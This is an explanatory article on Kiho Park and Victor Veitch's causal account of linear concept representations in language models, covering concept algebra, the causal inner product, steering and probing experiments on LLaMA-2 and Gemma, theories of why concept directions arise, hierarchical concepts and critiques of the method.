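# Kiho Park and Victor Veitch's causal approach to language model representations

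## What Veitch's group means by a concept

Kiho Park and Victor Veitch are statisticians who study how language models represent concepts such as gender, tense, or the language of a text. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called vectors, and computes the next word from them. Researchers who want to read or control a model often look inside these vectors for a direction that stands for a concept, such as "French" or "female". They often find something, but few of them define the concept beforehand, so it is harder to say how what they found relates to it. Veitch's group starts with a definition taken from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of interventions. The group identifies a concept by what would change in the output if only that concept took a different value. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in very little besides gender,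 so the pair partly defines the concept of gender.

This fits a wider interest of Veitch's. Veitch said in a University of Chicago profile from around the time of the appointment, *Victor Veitch, New UChicago Data Science Faculty, Builds “Safe and Credible” AI*, that every applied problem in data science comes down to the question "what is going to happen in the world if I do X?", and that a correlation or a prediction does not answer it. The university's staff page *Victor Veitch* (2023) lists Veitch as an assistant professor of statistics and data science and a research scientist at Google. Park did doctoral work under Veitch in the same statistics department, and the University of Chicago (2026) scheduled Park's dissertation defence for April 2026. Park's 2026 paper also gives Chicago as the affiliation.

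Park co-wrote four of the group's papers on concepts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023; published at a conference in 2024) defines what it means for a direction to represent a concept. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the definitions to categories and hierarchies. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson, Park and colleagues, 2025) builds that hierarchy into a tool that breaks a model's vectors down into candidate concepts. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) shows how to change one concept while disturbing the others as little as possible.

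The same line of work includes three papers that Park did not co-write. The first, on "concept algebra" in image models, is the source of the approach. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) is about why concept directions arise. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch discuss what a successful edit to a network proves.

### From a prompt to a word

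Park's definitions apply at one place in a language model, the last step before a word comes out. By then the model has turned the text so far, x, into a single context vector λ(x), which the papers call an embedding. The model also stores a word vector γ(y), or unembedding, for every word y that it can produce. (Strictly, it stores one for every token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. LLaMA-2, the model in Park's first experiments, has about 32,000.) To score a word, the model multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products, which gives λ(x)·γ(y). A rule known as the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

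P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), where the sum runs over all words y′.

Consider a toy model with two-coordinate vectors and a three-word vocabulary. The context "Long live the" has the vector (2, −1), and the word vectors are (1, 0) for "king", (1, 1) for "queen" and (−1, 0) for "banana". The scores are 2, 1 and −2, and the softmax gives "king" 72%, "queen" 27% and "banana" about 1%. "King" and "queen" differ only in the second coordinate, so changing that coordinate of the context vector from −1 to 1 roughly swaps their probabilities, while "banana" stays at about 1% or less. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that some direction in a real model's space plays a similar role to the second coordinate here, though nobody expects gender to have a coordinate of its own.

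Park and colleagues treat a concept as a variable W that the prompt X influences and that in turn influences the output Y. The variable is latent, meaning that nobody observes it directly. Their slides for a December 2023 workshop talk illustrate this with the prompt "He is the" and two concepts, gender and language. The next word is "king", "queen", "roi" or "reine", depending on the values of the two concepts.

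Each concept variable W has two counterfactual outputs. Y(W = 0) is the word that would come out if W were male, and Y(W = 1) is the word that would come out if W were female and everything else stayed the same. The pairs ("man", "woman") and ("king", "queen") are examples. To simplify the exposition, Park and colleagues consider only concepts with two values, and they give each concept an order, so that male⇒female is the reverse of female⇒male. They also assume that a reader can tell the concept's value from the output, as "king" implies male. A list of word pairs is therefore enough to specify a concept, and people can write the list without looking inside the model.

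Park and colleagues use "causal" to describe how a prompt affects a concept and how that concept affects the output word. In much other research on the insides of neural networks, causal claims are about components, and researchers test them by altering a component and observing what changes further along. Park and colleagues say explicitly that they do not interpret the model's parameters or the activity of its intermediate layers. A finding about gender in their framework therefore describes how gender shapes the output, without identifying the part of the network responsible.

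The quality of the definition depends a good deal on the pairs. Park and colleagues took the pairs for most of their concepts from an existing collection of word analogies, and for languages they used translations. These look reasonable. For a concept they call frequent⇒infrequent, they used common and uncommon synonyms. One of their examples is "bad" and "terrible", which surely differ in strength as well as frequency. So "differs only in W" is an idealization, and some lists of pairs come closer to it than others.

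A more serious limit is that many concepts have no such pairs of words. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) makes this objection, using truthfulness as the example. "Paris" is a true completion of "The capital of France is" and a false completion of "The capital of Italy is", so the word is neither true nor false by itself. Truthfulness is also the sort of concept that people who care about honesty in language models most want to find. The objection is to specifying a latent concept variable by pairs of single words, not to the idea of such a variable.

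### Concept algebra

The latent variable comes from work on pictures. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, studied models that produce an image from a written prompt, mainly Stable Diffusion. (The colleagues are Jeffrey Negrea and Veitch.) They begin with how the training data came about. The world produces an image Y, a person looks at it, and the person writes a caption X. Let C stand for everything about the image that matters to someone writing a caption. Whether the picture shows a mathematician belongs to C, and whether pixel 14 is red does not. A concept is any variable whose value C settles. The model has to run this process backwards, from caption to image, and it can do so by way of C:

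p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | c) p(c | x) dc.

On this view, a prompt usually sets a probability distribution over a concept's values rather than fixing one value. Wang and colleagues call this a concept distribution. For example, the prompt "a person" leaves sex open, and "a nurse" makes a hospital background likely without requiring one. Using distributions instead of single values also gives a meaning to edited representations that no prompt could have produced.

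Next they need a representation of the prompt in which separate concepts add up. They choose the score:

s[x](y) = ∇_y log p(y | x).

For any image y, the score gives the direction in which to change the pixels to make the image more probable under the prompt x. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. It already estimates the score to determine each step, so the representation requires no extra training. The representation is unusual because it is a function that returns a different vector for every image, rather than a single list of numbers.

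To see why the score has the additive property, suppose that one part of the image depends only on concept Z, another only on concept W, and the rest on neither. The probability of the image is then the product of a Z factor, a W factor and a factor that doesn't depend on Z or W. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so the score has one term for each factor. Subtracting the score of a fixed baseline removes the third term and leaves the sum of a Z term and a W term, each within its own subspace (set of directions).

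To find the subspace for a concept, Wang and colleagues write prompts that they hope differ only in that concept, such as "a man" and "a woman" for sex. When they subtract one prompt's score from the other's, what the prompts share cancels, and the difference points along the sex subspace. They prove that a concept with L possible values needs at most L − 1 dimensions, so one difference is enough for sex. For artistic style, which has many more values, they use prompts in 28 styles, from Art Deco to Dutch Golden Age, and argue that the subspace stays small because style breaks down into simpler attributes such as colour and brushstroke.

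The edit itself replaces the part of the score that lies in the subspace and keeps the rest. If P is the projection onto the subspace for Z (the operation that keeps only the part of a vector lying in it), then

s_edit = (I − P) s[original prompt] + P s[new prompt].

The model makes this substitution at every step of the cleaning, and recomputes P each time because the image has changed.

All this depends on the choice of prompts. If Stable Diffusion tends to dress men and women differently or put them in different places, those differences will not cancel and will end up in the "sex" subspace. Wang and colleagues say that suitable prompts are often not too hard to find, which may be true, but the theory provides no way to verify that a given pair is suitable.

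Several of the experiments are demonstrations that readers judge by eye. Wang and colleagues turned "a black dog sitting on the beach" into a picture of a cat on a beach. The prompt "a portrait of a mathematician" nearly always produced a man, but when they swapped in the sex component of "a person", they got a mixture of men and women, as the distributional account predicts. They also put the average of the scores for "a male nurse" and "a female nurse" into the sex subspace of a nurse portrait and got androgynous figures. This last result is perhaps the most interesting, because the averaged score need not match any English prompt, yet the edit still affected sex and apparently little else.

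Wang and colleagues also ran a study with human raters. They chose seven styles and seven subjects that would seldom occur together in training data, such as Baroque painting and a nuclear power plant. For each of the 49 combinations, they produced images in three ways: by asking for the combination directly, by concept composition (adding the style's score to the subject's score without projection), and by concept algebra. Ten raters then ranked the results by how well they showed the style and kept the subject. They preferred concept algebra in 47.6% of cases, composition in 16.4%, and direct prompting in 16.2%, and judged all three bad in the remaining 19.8%. The standard errors are around two percentage points, much smaller than concept algebra's lead.

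The comparison with composition is the most informative, because composition differs from concept algebra mainly in lacking the projection. But the concept algebra runs also used only the original prompt for the first fifth of the steps, to preserve the subject, which may explain some of their advantage.

### When two concepts count as separate

The argument for adding scores assumed that the image has one part for Z and another for W. Wang and colleagues call this assumption causal separability. Formally, there must be quantities Y_Z, Y_W and ξ, each computable from the image, which together determine the image through a smooth and reversible function, and which satisfy

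p(y_Z, y_W, ξ | z, w) = p(ξ) p(y_Z | z) p(y_W | w).

In practice, this means that one could draw the features that belong to Z without knowing the value of W. Their example of a failure is sex and species, with humans and deer as the two species. One could draw fur or skin, and a snout or a nose, without knowing the sex. But every feature that shows the sex depends on the species, because a male deer has antlers and a man does not. Wang and colleagues tested this by computing a sex direction from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass" and using it to try to make a portrait of a nurse male. It did not work, although a sex direction from "a man" and "a woman" had worked on nurses. The theory predicts this failure, but this is a single demonstration.

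Park and colleagues could hardly have kept this definition for language models, where the output is one word from a fixed list and there is nothing smooth to take apart. Theirs is much simpler. They call W and Z causally separable when every combination of values, w for the one and z for the other, has a well-defined output Y(w, z). Gender and language pass, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four places. English⇒French and English⇒Russian fail, since setting one to French and the other to Russian would call for a word that is in both languages at once. (In concept algebra one would treat language as a single concept with three values, and it would take up at most two dimensions.)

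Park's condition for separability depends only on which combinations of the two concepts exist in the possible outputs, not on how often they occur. If most French text were about men, gender and language would be correlated in the data, but they would still be separable because "reine" exists. Later work does not always use this definition. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which applies Park's framework to multilingual models, instead calls two concepts separable when intervening on one does not change the distribution of the other.

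The deer example shows how much looser Park's condition is than the one it replaced. Sex and species were the earlier paper's standard example of failure, but they seem to pass Park's condition because "man", "woman", "buck" and "doe" are all words. Park and colleagues do not discuss the case. The definition of separability no longer guarantees that the step from male to female is the same for deer as for people. It may still be the same, since words are not pictures and "doe" may stand to "buck" as "woman" stands to "man" even though antlers have no human counterpart. Finding out requires measuring the model's word vectors.

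## Park's definition of linear representation and the causal inner product

Researchers used "linear representation" in at least three senses when Park and colleagues took up the subject. In the first, which goes back to work on word vectors in 2013, a concept such as gender is a shared direction, so the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". In the second, the concept is whatever lets a linear probe (a linear classifier) read its value from the model's vectors. In the third, the concept is a steering vector, which changes the concept in the output when added to the model's internal vector. A direction that fits one of these definitions need not fit the others.

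This looseness matters more now that the phrase is so common. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Much of this work assumes the hypothesis to justify a linear tool, without testing it. Evidence from a probe in one layer can then end up supporting a steering method in another.

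Park and colleagues precisely defined the shared-direction sense of linear representation and proved that it leads to the other two. They needed two definitions because word vectors and context vectors are in separate spaces.

### A direction among words

A concept W has a word-side direction γ_W if every counterfactual pair satisfies

γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = α γ_W, with α > 0.

The number α may vary from pair to pair, so the steps can differ in length, but they must all point the same way. Suppose a toy model has four words, with "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (2, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (3, 1). The step from male to female is (2, 0) in both languages, and the step from English to French is (1, 1) for both sexes. Both concepts therefore have a word-side direction.

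The link to probing takes one line. In the ratio of two softmax probabilities the denominators cancel, which leaves

log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = λ(x)·(γ("queen") − γ("king")) = α λ(x)·γ_W.

Given that the next word is one of the pair, the log-odds of one word over the other are a linear function of the context vector, with coefficients given by γ_W. A linear probe has the same form, but its coefficients are learned from examples.

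A probe can pick up correlated concepts during that training. Suppose again that most French text is about men. A probe trained to tell French contexts from English ones will do better if it also picks up signs of maleness, so its "French" direction will be partly a gender direction. The word-side direction doesn't have this problem, because it comes from differences such as "roi" minus "king", in which gender cancels regardless of how often French text mentions men.

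This protection depends on how good the pairs are. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* points out that "king" and "queen" also differ in their first letter and in their rank in a deck of cards. Averaging over many pairs should help, since "actor" and "actress" differ in gender but not in card rank. However, Park and colleagues had only 11 pairs for gender.

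### A direction among contexts

Steering acts on the context vector, so it needs a direction in the other space. Consider two contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", with vectors λ₀ and λ₁. They should satisfy two conditions:

P(W=1 | λ₁) / P(W=1 | λ₀) > 1, and P(W, Z | λ₁) / P(W, Z | λ₀) = P(W | λ₁) / P(W | λ₀)

for every concept Z that is causally separable from W. The first condition makes the target value more likely in the second context. The second keeps the odds on Z the same once W is known. If λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of one vector λ_W for all such pairs of contexts, then λ_W is the context-side direction.

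Park and colleagues prove that this direction must satisfy

λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0.

This is because, by the log-odds formula above, moving from λ₀ to λ₁ changes the log-odds between two words that differ only in Z by a multiple of (λ₁ − λ₀)·γ_Z, and the second condition requires that change to be zero. The steering theorem follows. Adding cλ_W to any context vector raises the odds of "queen" over "king" as c grows, but doesn't affect the odds of "roi" over "king".

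In the toy model, a gender steering vector needs a positive product with (2, 0) and a zero product with (1, 1), and (2, −2) has both. Adding it to a context raises the score of "queen" over "king" by 4, which multiplies the odds by about 55, and leaves "roi" against "king" unchanged. Adding the word-side direction (2, 0) would also raise "queen" over "king" by 4, but it would raise "roi" over "king" by 2 and so multiply the odds of French by about 7. The best probe for gender is thus a poor steering vector in this model. (The theorem concerns the odds within a pair. Park and colleagues themselves later objected that score differences are not probabilities, since other words compete too.)

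### Why ordinary angles settle nothing

One might expect the angle between (2, 0) and (1, 1), which is 45 degrees, to give warning that the two concepts will interfere. But the model's predictions don't determine that angle. Take any invertible matrix A, replace every word vector γ by Aγ, and replace every context vector λ by A⁻ᵀλ, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. Then

(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ) = λ·γ,

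so every score and every prediction stays the same. Adding one fixed vector to all the word vectors makes no difference either, because it shifts all the scores in a context equally. The training objective depends only on the predictions, so it gives no reason to prefer one version to another.

In the toy model, let A subtract the second coordinate of each word vector from the first. "Roi" moves to (0, 1) and "reine" to (2, 1), while "king" and "queen" do not move. Gender is still (2, 0), but language is now (0, 1), perpendicular to it. A context vector (a, b) becomes (a, a + b), and the score of "roi" is a + b both before and after. The two versions behave identically, but an analyst who measured cosines would call the concepts entangled in the first version and independent in the second.

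Some geometric facts survive such changes. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, studied how much two models can differ internally if they make exactly the same predictions. Earlier results had shown that the models' vectors match up to an invertible linear map, provided that they have the same number of coordinates and span the whole space. Marconato and colleagues dropped both assumptions and found that the match then holds only within the subspaces that affect the predictions. They also proved that, under suitable conditions, several linear properties hold either in all such models or in none. One such property is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". So it makes sense to treat parallel steps as a fact about what a model predicts, at least where those conditions hold, but a cosine needs further justification.

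### Choosing the angles

An inner product is a rule that combines two vectors into a number and so defines lengths and angles. Any inner product can be written as ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv for a suitable matrix M, and in ordinary geometry M is the identity. Park and colleagues choose M to make the inner product what they call causal, meaning that ⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩ = 0 whenever W and Z are causally separable.

With such an M, and enough separable concepts to span the space, Mγ_W is the context-side direction. It has a positive product with γ_W and a zero product with each γ_Z, as a steering vector must. Steering vectors can therefore be computed from word pairs, which are much easier to find than prompts that differ in only one concept. In the toy model, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5) is a suitable M. It sends the language direction (1, 1) to (0, 4), whose product with (2, 0) is 0, and the gender direction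 (2, 0) to (2, −2), the steering vector found above.

For a real model, working out M concept by concept would take thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues get round this with an assumption about words drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary: for separable W and Z, the quantities λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ are independent. Learning that a random word is French, for instance, should reveal almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Each word counts once here, however common it is, so a surplus of French text about men wouldn't violate the assumption. The proof needs only a lack of correlation:

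0 = Cov(λ_W·γ, λ_Z·γ) = γ_Wᵀ M Cov(γ) M γ_Z.

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together. Now suppose that there are d mutually separable concepts, where d is the number of coordinates, and put their directions, scaled to length one, into the columns of a matrix G. The right angles give GᵀMG = I, and the assumption makes GᵀM Cov(γ) MG a diagonal matrix, which Park and colleagues write as D⁻¹. Solving these two equations gives

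M⁻¹ = GGᵀ and Cov(γ) = G D⁻¹ Gᵀ.

If D is the identity, the two right-hand sides agree and M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, which anyone with the model's weights can compute. The toy matrix M above is the inverse of the four words' covariance matrix, which has rows (5/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/4).

Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing D and set it to the identity for convenience. Changing D rescales the d concepts in G but keeps them at right angles and leaves their steering vectors pointing the same way. However, it changes the angles between other concepts. In the toy model, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) also makes gender and language perpendicular and gives (2, −2) for steering. But the cosine between the gender direction and the combined step from "king" to "reine" is 0.71 under the earlier matrix and 0.89 under this one. So it seems unwise to read much into the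 exact similarity between two overlapping concepts.

The covariance formula solves the problem of the arbitrary A. If the word vectors change to Aγ, their covariance changes to A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and the A's cancel in the inner product. These angles are therefore the same in all equivalent versions of a model.

Yao, Li and Liu made this kind of check a general requirement in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (September 2026). They argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims, each incomplete until its proponents say which transformations merely redescribe the same representation. Every invertible linear map keeps parallel steps parallel, but only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve cosines, and rescaling changes lengths. Under an invertible map A, a steering vector v becomes Av while a probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw, although software stores both as the same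 kind of list. Yao and colleagues prove that, without extra structure such as an inner product, no rule except sending everything to zero converts probes into steering vectors consistently under all invertible maps. This is a problem for the common practice of training a probe and then adding its coefficients to the model's vectors. It is less of a problem for Park, who states the inner product explicitly, and Yao and colleagues credit the framework with making that assumption open to dispute.

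### The experiments on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues first tested these ideas in 2023 on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, now an old and small model. Each of its word vectors has 4,096 coordinates. The researchers chose 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capital letters, countries and their capitals, and pairs of languages. Each concept had only 4 to 63 word pairs because both words had to be single tokens. This excluded "princess", for example, which LLaMA-2 splits into "prin" and "cess". Some tokens also add noise because they have more than one use, such as the French word "est", which is also part of "estuary".

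In the first experiment, Park and colleagues tested whether the pairs for a concept share a direction. For each pair, they estimated the direction as the average difference over the other pairs, then measured how far the pair's own difference pointed along it. Leaving the pair out kept it from influencing the average it was compared with. For comparison, they did the same with 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the real pairs lined up with the direction much better than the random ones. The exception was the relation of a thing to its part, such as "bus" and "seats", which is perhaps unsurprising, since a bus has many parts besides seats.

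The second experiment compared every pair of the 27 directions under the causal inner product. Most of the products were close to zero, and the exceptions mostly made sense. The ten verb concepts overlapped with each other, as did the four language pairs. Capitalization overlapped with every language pair except the French-Spanish pair, possibly because those two languages have similar rules for capital letters.

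The near-zero values are weaker evidence than they look. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in size, so unrelated concepts would look nearly perpendicular anyway. Lee and colleagues also cite work showing that whitening, the change of coordinates that corresponds to the causal inner product, can make random vectors nearly perpendicular. As a further check, Park and colleagues found that λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ are uncorrelated across the vocabulary for separable concepts. But with M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the covariance of these two quantities equals the causal inner product of γ_W and γ_Z, so this check measures the same thing as the heatmap.

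The pattern of exceptions and the comparison with ordinary angles are more persuasive. In LLaMA-2, ordinary angles worked surprisingly well (the group's paper on the origins of linear representations discusses why), but they made the contrast between common and rare words overlap with many concepts that should be separate. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, ordinary angles showed no sensible pattern, while the causal inner product still did. Muchane and colleagues later found that their autoencoder extracted no meaningful features from word vectors unless the vectors were whitened first. *When Language Representations Interact* repeats the heatmap test for 28 pairs of languages in three newer models. Because right angles can arise by chance, it concentrates on the exceptions. The overlaps were larger between related languages, which chance wouldn't explain.

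To test the probing theorem, Park and colleagues took passages of random length from French and Spanish Wikipedia. The French-to-Spanish direction separated the French passages from the Spanish ones, and the gender direction did not. This is a fairly demanding test, because they had built the French-to-Spanish direction only from word pairs and had not matched the passages.

The steering test used 15 prompts after which LLaMA-2's most likely next word was "king". Park and colleagues added increasing multiples of Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W to the context vector and tracked two log-odds, "queen" against "king" and "King" against "king". The gender vector changed the first but barely affected the second, the capitalization vector did the reverse, and the French-to-Spanish vector changed neither much. After "Long live the", the strongest gender steering put "queen" first and pushed "king" out of the top five.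 Results were less clear-cut for other prompts. "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a" ended with "woman" ranked above "queen". For "The prince matured and eventually became the", the top token became "em", the beginning of "emperor", and then "queen" as the steering increased.

### Beyond word pairs and the last layer

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, the 2025 paper which criticized the use of single-word pairs, also presents a method that doesn't need them. The method takes contrasting prompts, such as a question with a true answer and the same question with a false one, and computes the difference between the model's internal vectors for the two. It assumes that these differences are scattered around the concept's true direction, roughly as values on a bell curve are scattered around their mean. Under that assumption,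 the best estimate of the direction is the sum of the differences after each is scaled to length one. The scaling can use ordinary length or a length based on Cov(γ), and in LLaMA-2 the two gave nearly the same direction.

With six example questions, this method picked the right answer on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers, 62.3% of the time on average across three sizes of LLaMA-2. Principal component analysis, an earlier way of extracting the direction, was right 60.7% of the time. The new method also steered gender and capitalization the right way at the last layer, where the older one steered them the wrong way. The new method therefore extends the approach to truthfulness, but true and false answers may also differ in length, tone or familiarity. Nothing in the method removes these differences, so the correlations that word pairs were meant to cancel can return.

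The restriction to the last layer is harder to remove because the proofs depend on the softmax, which acts only there. Lee and colleagues note that many experiments find probes and steering most effective in the middle layers, such as the fifteenth layer of one 28-layer model. They propose that anyone who claims a linear representation should name the model, layer, feature and data, and say whether they mean that the feature is readable or that the model uses it.

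Lee and colleagues also argue that the three senses can be unified at any layer, because adding a vector v to a representation always raises its product with v. This guarantees the intended change but doesn't prevent others. In the toy model, adding (2, 0) raises the gender reading but also shifts the language, which Park's construction is designed to prevent. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines an inner product on the vectors that change with the input, under which a model's basic directions are perpendicular to one another. Lee and colleagues list as an open problem why linear structure should show up more clearly in the middle of a network than at the end, where the theory applies.

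## Why concept directions arise, and how hierarchies are represented

Park's definition lets researchers check whether a model has a direction for gender, but it doesn't explain why training would produce one. The geometry might reflect what words mean, or it might be a by-product of the training method. Some of it might even appear in any collection of high-dimensional vectors.

### How training could make steps parallel

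In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, including Veitch, use Park's definition and word pairs and try to derive parallel steps from a simplified picture of language. In this picture, a word is a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and female, and the word fixes the value of every concept. A context fixes only some of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open. The language model has to learn the probabilities of the open concepts given the fixed ones.

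Suppose that the odds of female over male are the same in every context that leaves gender open. This holds if gender is independent of all the other concepts. Since the log-odds within a pair are the product of the context vector and the pair's step,

λ·(γ("queen") − γ("king")) = λ·(γ("woman") − γ("man"))

for every such context vector λ. The two steps therefore agree in all the directions that these contexts span. However, the condition is strict. In real text, the odds of "she" over "he" are surely different after a sentence about a nurse and after one about a miner. For concepts that depend on each other, Jiang and colleagues prove only that a concept's steps lie in a subspace of small dimension.

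Their main argument is about contexts that do fix gender. If the next word must be female, "king" should have a probability of zero. The softmax never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the scores of "queen" and "king". Let v be the step from "king" to "queen", and let λ₁ and λ₀ be the vectors of a female and a male context. In simplified form, the part of the training loss that concerns this pair is

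L(v) = exp(−v·λ₁) + exp(v·λ₀).

This is also the loss of a linear classifier with weights v trained to distinguish λ₁ from λ₀. Many classifiers can do that, but an earlier theorem shows that under gradient descent, the standard training method, the direction of v converges to that of the max-margin classifier. This is the classifier with the largest distance between its boundary and the nearest examples. The step from "man" to "woman" has to separate the same two contexts, so it converges to the same direction.

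For example, take λ₁ = (1, 2) and λ₀ = (−1, 2), and let the two word steps start in opposite directions, at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The max-margin direction is (1, 0). During training, the first coordinate of each step grows without limit and the second shrinks towards zero, so the steps become nearly parallel.

This argument covers only a sub-problem of training, in which contexts fix a single concept and the context vectors do not change. Jiang and colleagues argue that this sub-problem matters most for the geometry, because near-zero probabilities require the largest gaps between scores. They also extend the proof to context vectors that change during training. If all the vectors start perpendicular and equally long, which is roughly true of random vectors in many dimensions, the difference λ₁ − λ₀ also becomes parallel to the word steps.

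A model's predictions don't determine its angles, but gradient descent from a random start may still favour some angles over others, which may explain why ordinary angles were so meaningful in LLaMA-2. If two concepts are unrelated, fixing one leaves the odds on the other unchanged, so the inner product of the context-side step for one and the word-side step for the other is zero. If each concept's two steps also point in the same direction, the word-side directions for the two concepts must be perpendicular in the ordinary sense. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the steps may not align perfectly in a real model. That could be why ordinary angles failed in Gemma-2B, but they did not test this explanation.

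They tested the theory on small artificial data sets, with three to seven concepts linked at random. The average cosine between steps for the same concept was between 0.97 and 1.00 among words, among contexts, and between the two. The vectors had only as many coordinates as there were concepts, so chance can't explain this. Because the links were random, the result didn't depend on matched odds either. The linear structure also remained when they left out some contexts and words, or used fewer coordinates than concepts.

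In the simulations, different concepts were nearly perpendicular when there were enough dimensions, even if the concepts depended on each other. Jiang and colleagues suggest this happens because the steps grow long while the inner products between different concepts stay moderate, which makes the cosines small. So even a right angle that isn't due to chance is weak evidence that a model represents two concepts as unrelated.

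The evidence from LLaMA-2 is also weaker. Jiang and colleagues estimated context-side directions by averaging the differences between context vectors for the same book passages in two languages. They compared these with the word-side directions of the 27 concepts from Park's first paper. The French-Spanish context direction was closer to related word directions than to others, as the theory predicts, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. They attributed this to the complexity of natural language and to concepts that need more than one dimension.

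### From directions to vectors

Word pairs can define a contrast such as male and female, but not an attribute such as "is an animal", because "dog" has no counterpart that differs only in not being an animal. In the 2025 paper on hierarchies, Park and colleagues therefore replace pairs with sets. Each attribute has a set of words, and "dog" is in both the mammal and animal sets. One attribute is subordinate to another if its set lies inside the other's.

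Park and colleagues also place a stronger requirement on steering vectors. Adding the animal vector to a context should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between mammals and birds. Otherwise it would partly be a mammal vector or a bird vector. Adding a vector ℓ changes the score of each word y by ℓ·g(y), where g(y) is the whitened word vector, so the odds between "dog" and "owl" stay the same only if the animal vector has the same product with both. They prove that the animal vector has the same positive product with every animal word and, for a suitable choice of origin, a product of zero with every other word.

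This common value gives the concept a length as well as a direction. Park and colleagues choose the length so that ℓ·g(y) = ‖ℓ‖² for every word in the set. The projection of every animal word onto the animal vector is then the animal vector itself. Because concepts now have lengths, their vectors can be added and subtracted, and the step from mammal to bird is the bird vector minus the mammal vector.

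For example, a model could have three words, "dog" at (1, 1, 0), "owl" at (1, −1, 0) and "rose" at (0, 0, 1). The animal vector is (1, 0, 0), since its product is 1 with both animals and 0 with "rose". If "dog" is the only mammal and "owl" the only bird, the mammal vector is (1, 1, 0) and the bird vector is (1, −1, 0). Mammal minus animal is (0, 1, 0) and bird minus mammal is (0, −2, 0), and both are perpendicular to the animal vector.

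Park and colleagues prove that, whenever such vectors exist, a parent's vector is perpendicular to the difference between its vector and a child's, and to the difference between two of its children's vectors. The differences between successive levels of a hierarchy, such as animal to mammal and mammal to dog, are also perpendicular to each other. The researchers represent a category with several values as a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one value's vector at each corner. Mammal, bird, fish and reptile would form a tetrahedron whose edges are perpendicular to the animal vector.

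They tested this on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B using WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each category, they used some of the words to estimate a vector ℓ that had nearly equal dot products with those words and separated them from the rest, then tested it on the words they had held out. Under the theory, ℓ·g(y)/‖ℓ‖² should be 1 if the word belongs to the category and 0 if it doesn't. In Gemma, the values were near 1 for held-out members and near 0 for random words. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the values for held-out members were no longer near 1. The results for LLaMA-3 were much the same.

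### The nonsense objection

An early version of the paper won a workshop prize in 2024, and critics soon ran its code on categories that should not have produced the same geometry. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported results for emotions and for five groups of random words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". In the plots, joy looked perpendicular to sadness, though one might expect them to point in opposite directions. The nonsense groups formed polytopes as neat as those for animals. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues attributed these results to the whitening and the high dimension, which together make almost any two directions nearly perpendicular.

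If a model had as many coordinates as words, whitening could make all the word vectors perpendicular to one another and equally long. The vector for any category would then be the average of its words' vectors. The vectors for a category of "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" and its subcategory of "toaster" and "jelly" would satisfy Park's theorem exactly, as would those for any other nested sets. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 coordinates, so the result wouldn't be exact, but it could still be close.

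The critics are right that finding a polytope isn't evidence by itself. Any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and four points in 2,048 dimensions almost never lie in one plane. How closely a category's words gather around its corner could count as evidence. One commenter on the LessWrong post drew words at random from Gemma's vocabulary and also got polytopes, but they were smaller than the ones for animals. Park acknowledged in a reply to the critics that real words are somewhat scattered around the corners.

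High dimension alone does not explain the parent-child result well, though. If the animal and mammal vectors were unrelated and equally long, they would be nearly perpendicular, and mammal minus animal would be at about 135 degrees to animal, not 90. The theorem requires the two vectors to overlap by a specific amount. Animal would be nearly perpendicular to bird minus mammal even if the vectors were unrelated, however, so finding that angle is weak evidence for the theorem.

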